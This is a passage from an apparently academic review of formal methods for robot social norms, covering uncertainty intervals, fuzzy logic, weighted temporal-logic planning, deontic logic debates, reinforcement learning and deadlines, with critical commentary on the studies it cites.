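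The experimenter then typed in the correct label, and Pepper asked up to three yes/no questions, chosen at random, about whether it was permitted to do one of six things. The experimenter typed the answers, based on earlier norm studies. Pepper ended up with these permissions:

| Action | Bathroom | Classroom | Library | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talk loudly | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] | [1, 1] |
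| talk quietly | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] | [0.5, 1] |
| be quiet | [1, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [0, 0.5] | [1, 1] |
| listen | [1, 1] | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] | [1, 1] |
| watch | [0, 0] | – | [1, 1] | – | [1, 1] |
| walk | [1, 1] | – | – | [1, 1] | – |

(In their text, Ayub and Wagner say that Pepper never asked about watching in the library, which contradicts their table.)

After the first answer about a norm, Pepper set its interval to [0, 0] or [1, 1], which means complete certainty in Dempster-Shafer theory. Of the 24 stored permissions, 18 have such an interval. Pepper could ask at most six questions per type of room, and the table accounts for all of them. Each of the 18 permissions rests on one answer, and the six questions that Pepper repeated each got the opposite answer the second time, so no answer was confirmed. Under the 2017 algorithm, with the weights used above,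 a first "yes" would have produced the much less certain interval [0.2, 1].

Pepper also handled contradictions differently. When the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in one library and then that it was permitted in the other, Pepper changed [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The 2017 rule with equal weights would have given [0.5, 0.5]. Widening the interval after a contradiction makes sense, but a "yes" followed by a "no" presumably produced the [0.5, 1] entries. The same two answers can therefore make an action look mostly forbidden or mostly permitted, depending on their order.

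The three questions took about ten seconds per place, which suggests that a robot could collect norms this way without much trouble to its hosts. Ayub and Wagner left having Pepper act on the norms to future work.

### Strength, prevalence and certainty

A value of 0.6 for the quiet norm could mean that the staff care only mildly about quiet, that 60 per cent of readers keep quiet, or that the robot has little evidence, most of which supports the norm. If the staff care only mildly, the robot can speak when that is useful. If they insist on quiet but many readers ignore them, it should still be quiet. If it has too little evidence, it should ask a librarian.

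Malle and colleagues treat normative demand and prevalence as separate parameters. The two usually rise together, but when a norm is going out of fashion, people may still demand it after many have stopped following it. Nearly everyone may also follow a weakly demanded norm because it benefits them. A robot could estimate demand from how forcefully people remind each other of the norm and how they react to violations. Malle and colleagues expect a designer to supply a starting value for prevalence, which the robot corrects by watching and questioning people.

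The 2017 intervals contain neither parameter. In the library and boardroom test, their centres approximate the share of people who *say* that an action is permitted. Using observed behaviour instead adds another problem. Sarathy and colleagues count an observed action as an endorsement of the norm that allows it, so a reader who talks loudly despite the sign would count as evidence that loud talking is permitted.

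### One scale for all three deontic types

Malle and colleagues also suggest putting the deontic types on a single scale, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. Values in between express weaker demands, so 0.6 might mean that the community merely suggests an action. They cite a proposal to represent prevalence as an interval around this value. That would bring the ambiguity back, because a wide interval could mean either that few people follow the norm or that the robot has hardly any data.

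Whether such a scale can separate a weak duty from a permission depends partly on whether people do so. Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, asked people in one study to rank 23 words from "not prescribed" to "very strongly prescribed", or a similar set for prohibitions. In a second study, nearly 400 other people rated such words from 1 to 10. For words in both studies, average ranks and ratings correlated at 0.98. The ratings supported these two orderings, among others:

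- **Prescription:** optional, appropriate, expected, insisted on, required.
- **Prohibition:** optional, tolerated, frowned upon, unacceptable, barred, forbidden.

The confidence intervals of neighbouring words did not overlap, except slightly for "barred" and "forbidden". On average, then, English speakers distinguish the weakest prescriptions from permissions. The border between permissions and prohibitions is less clear, and Malle allows that "tolerated" could be a weak prohibition or a grudging permission. The participants judged words in isolation, so the studies do not show that people grade actual norms this finely when deciding what to do.

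A weak duty differs from an optional act in kind, not just in degree, because ignoring the duty breaks a norm, however minor. A robot whose estimate is [0.5, 0.7] can't tell from the scale which of the two it is dealing with. Averaging can also misrepresent what a community thinks. If half the community thinks that visitors must greet the librarian and the other half thinks that they must not, the average is 0.5, which means "permitted", although nobody holds that view.

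A safer design stores the deontic type separately and gives each obligation (O) or prohibition (F) a strength from 0 to 1. A weak duty is then an O with strength 0.1, and an optional act has neither an O nor an F. The robot can attach one uncertainty interval to the type and another to the strength. This takes more numbers per norm, but each number has one meaning. When norms conflict, the strengths can serve as violation costs, as in the cleaning robot of the next section.

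### Vague words and fuzzy logic

Some norms are vague even when nobody doubts them. For example, people may agree that they should keep an adequate distance in conversation, but no exact number of centimetres separates adequate from inadequate. Fuzzy logic represents a vague word with a membership function, which gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the word applies to each measurement. Two metres might be "low" to degree 0.8 and "medium" to degree 0.2. These degrees are not probabilities, since the robot may know the distance exactly.

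*SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024), an article in the International Journal of Social Robotics, presents an architecture built around this idea. It follows earlier work such as *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (2018). The architecture's membership functions can be trapezoidal, rising from 0 to 1, staying flat and falling back to 0. Fuzzy rules first interpret the situation as social if the distance is medium and as public if it is high. Further rules set the robot's manner, with medium volume in social situations and high volume in public ones.

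Suppose "medium" applies fully from 1 to 1.5 metres and then falls to 0 at 2.5 metres, while "high" rises from 0 to 1 over that last stretch. At 1.75 metres, the distance is medium to degree 0.75 and high to degree 0.25. If a medium voice is 60 decibels and a loud one 80, a weighted average gives 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 80 = 65 decibels. If the person steps back 10 centimetres, the voice rises by 2 decibels, whereas a strict boundary at that point would make it jump by 20. SONAR instead cuts off each rule's output function at the rule's degree and merges the shapes before computing a value, but the effect is similar.

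SONAR stores obligations and prohibitions separately, as strict rules. One obliges the robot to greet a person at a social distance whom it has not yet greeted. Another forbids it from starting a topic before the greeting. The strict rules therefore determine whether the robot acts, while fuzzy logic mainly affects how it acts.

### What the SONAR experiments measured

In December 2022, 25 adults at Delft University of Technology each talked to a Nao robot twice, once with SONAR's norms switched on and once with a plain chatbot that used the same language model. The order was random. During each conversation they carried out five tasks:

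| Task | SONAR's expected response | Success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet the robot | greet and ask for a name | 96% | 0.96 |
| Put on a captain's hat | act as a subordinate | 100% | 0.69 |
| Tell a secret | reassure the person | 72% | 0.68 |
| Look at an object | start talking about it | 52% | 0.26 |
| Say goodbye | confirm and end the conversation | 64% | 0.57 |

Success averaged 77 per cent and accuracy 0.63. Accuracy is lower because it also counts responses at the wrong moment. In 11 cases the robot became deferential at the wrong time, sometimes because it had seen the hat lying on the table. Checking norms took little time. SONAR replied after 1.87 seconds on average, compared with 1.53 for the chatbot, though SONAR's delays varied much more.

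Participants enjoyed talking to SONAR more and rated its behaviour as more appropriate. It scored significantly higher on 21 of 65 questionnaire items, far more than chance would produce. The abstract also reports higher perceived trust, but the results section shows no significant difference in the level of trust, though participants said they would be more willing to follow SONAR's advice.

These ratings are weak evidence for fuzzy norms because SONAR, unlike the chatbot, also asked questions unprompted, gestured and commented on objects. Eight participants described the chatbot as more passive. The secret-telling task could have tested the rule that a low distance makes a situation personal, but nobody moved noticeably closer to the robot, so the robot had to rely on keywords such as "secret".

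Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad tested learning only in simulation. The robot already had rules such as "keep a medium distance in social situations" and had to learn what "medium" meant in each of two invented societies. It shifted each trapezoid towards the mean of the distances it observed and matched the width to their spread. After ten observations of a type of situation, its errors dropped sharply, even when it misread 20 per cent of the situations. But the two societies were very similar, with medium distances of 0.92 and 1 metre and identical voice levels. The robot also learns what people typically do, so in a library where readers usually talk too loudly, it would adopt their volume as normal.

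### From a degree to a decision

A fuzzy degree can set a volume directly, but many actions are all or nothing. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) discuss a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. The robot opens them if the user is dressed, and otherwise refuses unless the user is "highly distressed".

Fuzzy rules estimate distress from age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature, each with three levels. Each rule's weight is the lowest degree to which any of its conditions holds. The program then takes the weighted average of the rules' outputs, which are 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. Assadi and Inverardi count up to 243 rules, but that count includes a factor of three for the possible outputs. Only 81 rules are needed, one for each combination of levels.

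In their example the result is 0.635, above their threshold of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains on an undressed person. They justify the threshold by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6. But under their averaging formula, if only the medium and high rules apply, a result of 0.635 means that medium distress has 55 per cent of the weight. The threshold also brings back the sharp boundary that fuzzy logic was supposed to soften, since the robot keeps the curtains closed at 0.59 and opens them at 0.61. The case study is a calculation, with no trial on a robot or with patients.

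### Degrees in the library

Fuzzy logic can replace the quiet norm's 50-decibel limit with a gradual one, so that speech counts as increasingly "loud" from, say, 45 to 55 decibels. An uncertainty interval can record the degree of certainty that the norm applies in this library.

A robot must not use certainty to decide which of two conflicting norms to follow. It hears every day that it should be quiet, and with the weights used earlier, 20 confirming reports would give that norm an interval of [0.99, 1]. Shelves rarely fall, so it may have only two reports about warning people, which gives [0.36, 1]. If it followed the norm it was more certain of, it would stay quiet when a shelf was falling. It needs a separate value for how strongly each norm demands compliance, with a higher number for warning people than for being quiet.

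A fuzzy version of the book norm could treat a delivery as fully on time for the first ten minutes, then lower the degree steadily to 0 at 20 minutes. A book that arrives after 14 minutes would be on time to degree 0.6. This gradual decline suits a reader who would like the book soon, but not one whose train leaves in 11 minutes.

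## A cleaning robot with norms in temporal logic

To settle conflicts between norms, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, attach weights to formulas of linear temporal logic. Their example is a simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms with a person who wanders about, makes messes and talks on the phone. The robot has four norms:

| Norm | Formula | Weight |
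|---|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | G roomsClean | 1 |
| Do not get damaged | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | G ¬injured(h), for every human h | 40,000 |
| Do not talk to people who are speaking | G(¬talk U ¬talking(h)), for every human h | 5 |

The formulas contain no deontic operators. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat each one as obligatory, and its weight is the penalty for violating it for one time step. With these weights, one step with an injured person carries the same penalty as 200 steps of damage to the robot or 8,000 steps of interrupting.

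The last formula is slightly stricter than its English version. The "until" makes it false if someone never hangs up, even if the robot stays silent throughout. G(talking(h) → ¬talk) would constrain only the robot's behavior.

### From formulas to a plan

The robot plans in a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting under uncertainty. The model has a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. In the cleaning example, vacuuming removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery. At each step, the person changes rooms with probability 0.125 and, in most scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. The planner looks for a policy, a rule that selects the robot's next action.

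In such a model, the next state depends only on the present state and action, but norms often depend on the past. Whether the library robot owes someone a book, for example, depends on earlier requests. An automaton can keep track of this history. The automaton for G(requested → F delivered) needs two states, "nothing owed" and "book owed". A request moves it to the second state and a delivery moves it back. An endless run of events satisfies the norm if the automaton keeps returning to "nothing owed".

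Kasenberg and Scheutz use existing software to turn each formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. Its acceptance condition specifies which states a run must visit infinitely often and which it may visit only finitely often. The automaton for G roomsClean has two states, "unbroken" and "broken". The first dirty room moves it to "broken", where it stays.

The planner then combines the states of the world with the states of all the automata. In this product, "in the reading room, nothing owed" and "in the reading room, book owed" are different states, so the policy can choose different actions in them. Each additional norm multiplies the number of states.

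Earlier planners used such products to find the policy most likely to satisfy a formula. That method does not work for the cleaning robot because the person will eventually make a mess, so the probability of satisfying all four norms is zero whatever the robot does. Every policy, including one that leaves broken glass on the floor, gets the same score.

### Keeping or suspending a norm

Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore add a second kind of choice. At each step, the robot selects an ordinary action and also chooses whether to "keep" or "suspend" each norm. If it keeps a norm, the norm's automaton updates its state as usual, based on the current facts. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in the same state and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. A penalty at step t is multiplied by 0.99^t, so later penalties count slightly less.

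In one scenario, a puddle with three units of dirtiness lies in Room 1. Vacuuming it would damage the robot, but it loses one unit per step by evaporation. If the robot waits, the cleaning norm costs this much:

| Step | Puddle | Choice for the cleaning norm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 units | suspend | 1 |
| 1 | 2 units | suspend | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 unit | suspend | 0.9801 |
| 3 | gone | keep | 0 |

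The total is 2.9701. If the robot had not suspended the norm at step 0, the automaton would have moved to "broken" and the run could never have satisfied the norm. Suspension also gives the robot a reason to go on cleaning after a lapse. Under the plain formula, one mess makes G roomsClean false for good, whatever the robot does afterwards.

The planner finds the lowest-cost policy by value iteration. It starts with an estimate of each state's future cost, then repeatedly replaces each estimate with the cost of the best available choice plus the discounted average cost of the states that may follow, until the estimates converge. The planner rules out states from which the robot can no longer satisfy the formulas, even with suspensions.

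The robot plans once, before it moves. But it cannot foresee when the person will make a mess, so after each step it reconsiders its earlier choices to keep or suspend norms. Given what has happened so far, it selects the past choices that give the lowest sum of past cost and expected future cost.

### The puddle, the glass and the phone call

With only the cleaning norm, the robot vacuums for as long as it can and then recharges. The floor may get dirty while it recharges, but if the battery ran out, the robot would have to suspend the norm forever, for a total penalty of up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100.

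In the puddle scenario, the robot also has the norm against damage. Vacuuming would carry a penalty of at least 200 and waiting a penalty of 2.97, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in Room 2, the robot goes there and cleans it up while the puddle dries.

Broken glass in Room 1 does not go away on its own. It damages the robot if vacuumed and injures the person each time they walk in. In the first version of this scenario, the robot has no way to warn them. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 × 0.125 for the risk of injury, or 5,001 in all. Vacuuming it carries a penalty of only 200, so the robot vacuums the glass despite the damage.

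In the second version, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone in the other room. The robot needs one step to get there, and the probability that the call is still going on by then is 0.8. The expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the person can enter the room safely, so the robot leaves the glass on the floor and suspends the cleaning norm forever, at a cost of 100. The total of 103.96 is lower than the 200 for vacuuming, so the robot interrupts the call.

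Politeness contributes less than 4 to this total. If the norm against interrupting had weight w, the total for warning the person would be 0.792w + 100, which passes 200 when w is about 126. Above that weight, the robot would not interrupt the caller and would damage itself on the glass. A designer who considers interrupting about half as bad as damaging the robot would need this calculation to predict what the robot will do.

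Kasenberg and Scheutz do not give a cost for waiting beside the person until the call ends and then warning them. The person does not change rooms during a call, so waiting would be safe until they hang up, but they might then walk off before the robot warned them.

### Discounts, weights and missing permissions

The discount factor matters as much as the weights. With the same person, glass and four weights, raising it from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the penalty for a permanently dirty floor from 100 to 200. Warning the person then carries a total penalty of about 204, so the robot vacuums the glass instead.

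Discounting also makes later violations count for less. With a factor of 0.99, an injury 528 steps from now carries a penalty of about 198, so if the robot had to choose now, it would choose that injury over immediate damage to itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting debatable, but they use it because the total penalty over an endless run could otherwise be infinite. Averaging the penalty per step over an endless run would avoid this, but then any temporary violation, including a single injury, would count for nothing.

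Someone also has to choose the weights. The researchers chose the four in the example themselves, and no study tested whether people agreed with those weights or with the robot's decisions. Each weight also applies to every case of its norm. The formula contains only "injured", so a cut finger counts as much per step as a fatal wound.

The robot must know the probabilities in its model and observe the whole situation. In these scenarios, rough estimates of the probabilities would be enough. The penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is more than 200 as long as the person's chance of walking in is above about 0.5 per cent. In the phone scenario, the penalty would rise only to about 105 even if the call were certain to continue. The method does not cover the harder problem of a robot that does not know that the puddle is water, or where the person is.

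The robot's norms don't include permissions. If the library's staff allow a party, the designer has to rewrite the quiet norm as G((library ∧ ¬party) → ¬loud). The robot then behaves correctly, but it has no record that anyone gave permission, so it can't distinguish an act that somebody allowed from one that nobody regulated.

### Whether temporal logic can express norms

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that linear temporal logic may be unsuitable for real norms in general. His example is an invented privacy law with three sections:

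1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless one is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it excuses the company for collecting it, but the company never had permission to collect personal information, so it violated section 3 by collecting the medical information.

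Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never happens". Deontic logic defines permission as the counterpart of obligation, so he translates "permitted" as "happens at some point", though he has doubts about this translation. Section 3 then becomes two statements: if the company never collects personal information, it never collects medical information, and if it collects personal information at some point, it also collects medical information at some point. The company has collected both, so both statements are true and the translation wrongly classifies its conduct as legal.

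Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the translation. Being allowed to do something is quite different from going to do it. They write formulas for the possible courses of events instead. If A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for having a court order and D for collecting medical information, their three formulas simplify to these:

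- **Compliant:** G(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- **Excused:** F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → F B) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D)
- **Violating:** F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬F B)))

Here ∨ means "or" and F means "eventually". Every course of events satisfies exactly one of the formulas, and the company's conduct satisfies the last one because it includes D without C.

Neufeld (2023) argues in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the two sides mean different things by representing a norm. Governatori wants a formula that means "this is obligatory", while Alechina and her co-authors want one that describes the behaviour of someone who complies. Neufeld proves that no formula in linear temporal logic can both mean "this is obligatory" and be true of exactly the runs that comply.

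Suppose a formula Q means "quiet is obligatory" and is true of exactly the runs that comply with this duty. Then ¬Q means "quiet is not obligatory", which is a permission. No run can violate a permission, so all runs comply with it and ¬Q must be true of them all. Any quiet run would then make both Q and ¬Q true, which is impossible.

Kasenberg and Scheutz need only the second kind of formula, because their planner compares courses of events and never draws conclusions about what is obligatory. The drawback is that a person has to draw those conclusions before writing the formulas. In the privacy example, someone had to work out that an excuse is not a permission. According to Neufeld, Governatori accepts that such formulas are possible but regards this extra step as the problem.

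Neufeld automates this step. The designer writes the norms in a deontic logic that allows exceptions. A program goes through every combination of basic facts and uses a theorem prover to derive what is obligatory in each. If the prover can derive an obligation but cannot derive that the robot fulfils it, the program marks the combination as bad. The resulting temporal formula requires that no bad combination ever occurs.

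In Neufeld's example, one norm requires saving electricity when a room is empty, and under another, having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The two facts "empty" and "lights on" have four combinations, and only an empty room with the lights on is bad, so the program produces G ¬(on ∧ empty). The program can handle exceptions, definitions and ranked conflicts in the same way, but every additional fact doubles the number of combinations.

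The compiled formulas are less reliable for norms about actions, because they describe only states. For example, if an oncoming driver swerves into the robot's lane, the robot should sound its horn. A formula could describe the driver returning to their own lane, but the driver may do that without hearing a horn, or may not do it even if the robot sounds one.

Duties that follow a violation cause a deeper problem, because a formula is either true or false of a run. Suppose the norms are "do not interrupt" and "if you interrupt, apologise". A formula for full compliance rules out every interruption, so the duty to apologise adds nothing to it. A weaker formula could also accept runs in which an apology follows every interruption, but then the robot could interrupt any number of times and still satisfy it.

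Neufeld judges that the weighted formulas of Kasenberg and Scheutz could not handle such duties either, but there is some reason to doubt this. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) points out that with any positive weights, breaking both norms carries a larger penalty than breaking only the first. If the penalty is 5 for interrupting and 2 for failing to apologise, a robot that has to interrupt incurs 5 with an apology and 7 without one. The same calculation should work for the vacuum cleaner if each norm has its own automaton, since suspending one norm does not stop the other automaton from registering the interruption. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not test such a pair of norms.

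*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead uses a logic with an obligation operator and checks its formulas against the agent's decision process. In one example, the agent ought to reach a checkpoint at the next step with probability at least 0.7. If it slips towards a playground, it ought to return to the start with probability at least 0.6. These duties come from the rewards the designer placed on the states, so checking the formulas shows what the rewards oblige the agent to do, but not whether those duties match the community's norms.

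### Answering "why" questions

A robot can use the same formulas to justify its decisions. *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes a shopping robot whose owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It has a rule to leave with as many of the items as possible and a more important rule against leaving with anything it hasn't bought, so it buys the glasses and leaves without the watch.

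The program turns a question such as "Why didn't you leave with everything?" into a formula for what supposedly happened, and then takes up to three steps:

1. It checks whether the formula is true of what the robot did. If not, the robot corrects the questioner.
2. It looks for any course of action that would have made the formula false. If there is none, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible.
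3. Otherwise it adds the opposite of the formula as the most important rule, plans again and compares the new plan with the real one.

The new plan in this case is to pick up both items, pay for one and walk out. The robot replies that it could have left with everything, but that this would have broken more important rules. If the person asks which ones, the robot describes the theft.

The 2020 planner differs from the 2018 one in two ways that matter for norms. It has priorities as well as weights, so no number of lower-priority violations can outweigh a higher-priority one. It also penalizes a violated formula once instead of at every step. This removes the need to discount an endless series of penalties, but it gives the robot no reason to stop after the first violation. Under G ¬loud, a robot that has been loud once incurs no further penalty for continuing to be loud.

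Kasenberg and colleagues had already tested the wording of such explanations in 2019. Eighty-nine people read dialogues in one of three versions: the full system, a version with formulas translated almost word for word, or short general answers such as "The alternative was impossible." People found the full system easier to understand than either alternative and felt they better understood how it made decisions. They also trusted it more than the literal version. They did not trust it significantly more than the short answers (p = 0.06), although Kasenberg and colleagues count this result as a success in their discussion.

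The explanation method works only if the outcome of every action is certain, because it compares what actually happened with a single alternative. The person in the vacuum cleaner example moves at random, so the method could not explain why the robot interrupted the call. It would have to compare the interruption with many possible futures, and in most of them nobody steps on the glass in the next moment.

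### Learning to comply and computing the weights

Later researchers have tried to remove the need to know the probabilities in advance by using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. Alcaraz describes one of Neufeld's designs, in which the agent estimates the eventual reward of each action and the number of violations it will lead to. The agent then picks the most rewarding action among those with the fewest expected violations.

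Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) returned to temporal formulas in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*. The "restraining bolt" is named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. It originally rewarded an agent for satisfying formulas. In the 2024 version, each formula describes a violation and carries a penalty, so an agent can't earn extra reward by prolonging a situation in which it complies. The designer still had to find suitable penalties by trial and error.

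A year later, the same researchers replaced the guesswork with a calculation. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), the designer only ranks the norms, and an algorithm computes the smallest penalties that enforce the ranking. In the test, a simulated merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. Its most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid dangerous areas. The only route to the market leads through one such area. The merchant crosses it but avoids a second one, even though crossing that one would bring more goods.

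The computed weights were 15.5 for reaching the market and 57.5 for avoiding danger, so the less important norm has the larger weight. Presumably a smaller weight is enough to get the merchant to the market because it earns its reward there. A weight by itself therefore doesn't measure a norm's importance, and a designer who gave the most important norm the largest weight could get the wrong behaviour.

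The method also represents some permissions. In another test, the merchant is forbidden to cut wood, with a penalty of 88.1 for doing so, but is later allowed to cut wood if it has none. The permission is a reward of 88.1 that cancels the penalty. The method takes a lot of computing, and finding the two weights for the market example took about two and a half hours. The merchant's world is a small grid, and the researchers describe extending the method to neural networks as a major step they have yet to take. *Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026) continues the work on restraining bolts.

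*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* addresses a different gap, the agent's beliefs, by computing one violation count from the facts and another from what the agent believes. In one example, moving right might break a norm with weight 2, depending on a fact the agent doesn't know, while not moving right certainly breaks a norm with weight 1. The logic compares the worst cases, so the agent does not move right. A planner that minimizes the expected weight of violations, like the vacuum cleaner's, would move right if it considered the weight-2 violation less than 50 per cent likely. Comparing worst cases requires no probabilities, but it treats an unlikely violation the same as a nearly certain one.

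### Prices for the library norms

With invented weights, the library robot's norms could look like this:

- **Quiet:** G(library → ¬loud), weight 5
- **Warning:** G(danger → warn), weight 1,000
- **Book:** G(requested → F delivered), weight 1

When the shelf starts to fall, shouting a warning carries a penalty of 5 and staying silent a penalty of 1,000, so the robot shouts. The designer does not have to add an exception for danger to the quiet norm. The robot can still form a plan despite the conflict, and it does not derive arbitrary duties from it. The quiet norm's automaton pauses during the shout and resumes afterwards, so the robot has a reason to lower its voice again.

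The book norm works badly because its formula has no deadline. The robot receives no penalty for a late delivery, and discounting can even make delay preferable. If the robot has to interrupt someone to hand over the book, the penalty for interrupting is 5 now but only about 2.7 if it waits 60 steps. To make the robot hurry, the formula has to become false once the ten minutes are up.

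## Norms with deadlines and durations

The formula G(requested → F delivered) sets no deadline for bringing a book, so no record of past events can show it to be false, and monitoring software would never report a violation. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013), in *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, give the example of a seller who must hand out a receipt after payment. Without a deadline, she never breaks the norm because she can always promise to do it later. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2015), in *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents*, leave "sometime in the future" out of their norm language so that an agent can check every norm on a single step from one state to the next.

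A designer could express a deadline with the "next" operator by listing each step at which the book may arrive (now, the next step, the one after that, and so on). At one step per second, a ten-minute limit needs about 600 of these alternatives. This method also works only if all steps last equally long. For the patrol robot of Tumova and colleagues, a new step begins only when some statement about its location becomes true or false, so a step can last a second or several hours.

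### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, avoids this counting by attaching time intervals to its operators, as in F[0,10]. Its formulas describe signals, which are quantities such as distance or volume that have a value at every moment. The basic statements compare a signal with a threshold, as in "distance ≥ 1.2". G[a,b] p means that p holds at every moment from a to b time units from now, and F[a,b] p means that p holds at one or more moments in that interval.

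Each formula is true or false of a signal, but it also has a robustness, a number for how far the signal meets or misses it. The rules for computing it are short:

- For "distance ≥ 1.2", subtract 1.2 from the distance.
- For "not", change the sign.
- For "and", take the smaller value, and for "or" the larger.
- For G[a,b], take the smallest value in the interval, and for F[a,b] the largest.

A positive result means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative one that it violates it. Suppose a robot has to stay at least 1.2 metres away from a person for the next three seconds, or G[0,3](distance ≥ 1.2), and its sensor records these distances:

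| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Distance − 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The smallest margin is 0.1, so the robot met the norm with 10 centimetres to spare. If the distance at two seconds had been 1.1 metres, the robustness would have been −0.1. Under F[0,3](distance ≥ 1.2), the robot would only have to be 1.2 metres away at some point, and the robustness of the recorded trace would be 0.7.

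A planner can veto an action from the sign alone and use the size to choose between several permissible ones. But the size depends only on the worst moment, so a robot that comes as close as 1.1 metres for an instant gets the same −0.1 as one that stays that close for all three seconds. The sensor in the example also took only four readings, so the person may have been closer between them.

### Achieving a result and maintaining a state

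F[0,10] and G[0,10] correspond to two kinds of obligation that Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007) describe in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*. An achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once before the deadline, such as paying an invoice within 30 days. A maintenance obligation requires a state to hold the whole time, such as keeping a bank balance positive for 30 days after opening an account. Many prohibitions are maintenance obligations because they require the agent to keep avoiding a bad state.

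An agent can break a maintenance obligation at any moment before the deadline, when the duty ends, but it can break an achievement obligation only at the deadline itself. A monitor can therefore immediately report a robot that is too loud, but it can't report a book as late until the ten minutes are over, even if the robot has spent nine of them charging.

Missing a deadline may or may not end the duty. In Governatori and colleagues' invoice example, the customer still has to pay on day 31, and the violation also creates a duty to pay a fine. The duty to deliver a wedding cake, however, lapses after the party because nobody needs the cake by then. The couple may refuse to pay or claim damages, so a compensating duty can replace the original one.

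A compensating duty needs its own deadline, or the debtor can put it off forever. The fine in the invoice example has none, though Governatori and his co-authors note that such sanctions may need further deadlines. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) makes the fine for breaking quarantine due by the end of the month. Because a debtor can also miss a penalty's deadline, *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) defines compensation recursively, so that a penalty can have a penalty of its own. It also allows a stricter version, in which paying the second penalty does not make up for the original violation.

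A timed formula such as F[0,10] delivered, which requires delivery within ten minutes of a request, does not specify what the robot should do after missing the deadline. If the robot has not brought a requested book by then, the formula is false for that request, and nothing the robot does later can change that. A planner that only tries to avoid violations would have no reason to bring the book in the eleventh minute.

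### An obligation in three parts

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, write an obligation as a precondition that triggers it, a postcondition that fulfils it, and a duration. In their simulated orchard, an agent with the role of cleaner who finds the river more than 30 per cent polluted must have cleaned it within 20 steps. The library's book norm has the same form:

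- **Precondition:** reader r has asked for book b and does not have it.
- **Postcondition:** r has b.
- **Duration:** 10 minutes.

A second obligation can specify what the robot does when it is late. Its precondition is that r asked more than ten minutes ago and still has no book, its postcondition is that the robot has apologised and given a new estimate, and its duration is one minute. The designer must also specify whether the first obligation continues after its deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, who use nearly the same three parts, keep a separate list of the norms that end at their deadlines. The obligation to bring the book would not normally be on that list, but it should be if the reader has a train to catch.

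The precondition remains true while the reader waits, so a program that restarted the clock whenever it found the precondition true would postpone the deadline forever. In an example from Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, people have ten minutes to leave after a fire alarm starts, and continued ringing gives them no extra time. But if someone announces "leave within ten minutes" over a loudspeaker and repeats it two minutes later, people arguably get two more minutes. Their system therefore lets a designer specify whether one application of a norm blocks later ones or cancels earlier ones. The first application of the book norm should block later ones, so that a reader who asks again after eight minutes does not have to wait another ten.

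In the logic of Soldà and colleagues, the program carries an obligation forward from one moment to the next until it is fulfilled, its deadline arrives, or another rule cancels it. A reader who says "Never mind, I found it" could trigger the cancelling rule.

An agent can represent a norm's duration without taking it into account when planning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents collect rewards until a precondition comes true, then plan to reach the postcondition. If several obligations are active, they handle the oldest first, and the reward for fulfilling one does not depend on the time left. If a shelf started to fall while a library robot built this way was fetching a book, the robot would finish fetching the book before warning a reader about the shelf. Handling the most urgent obligation first would solve this case.

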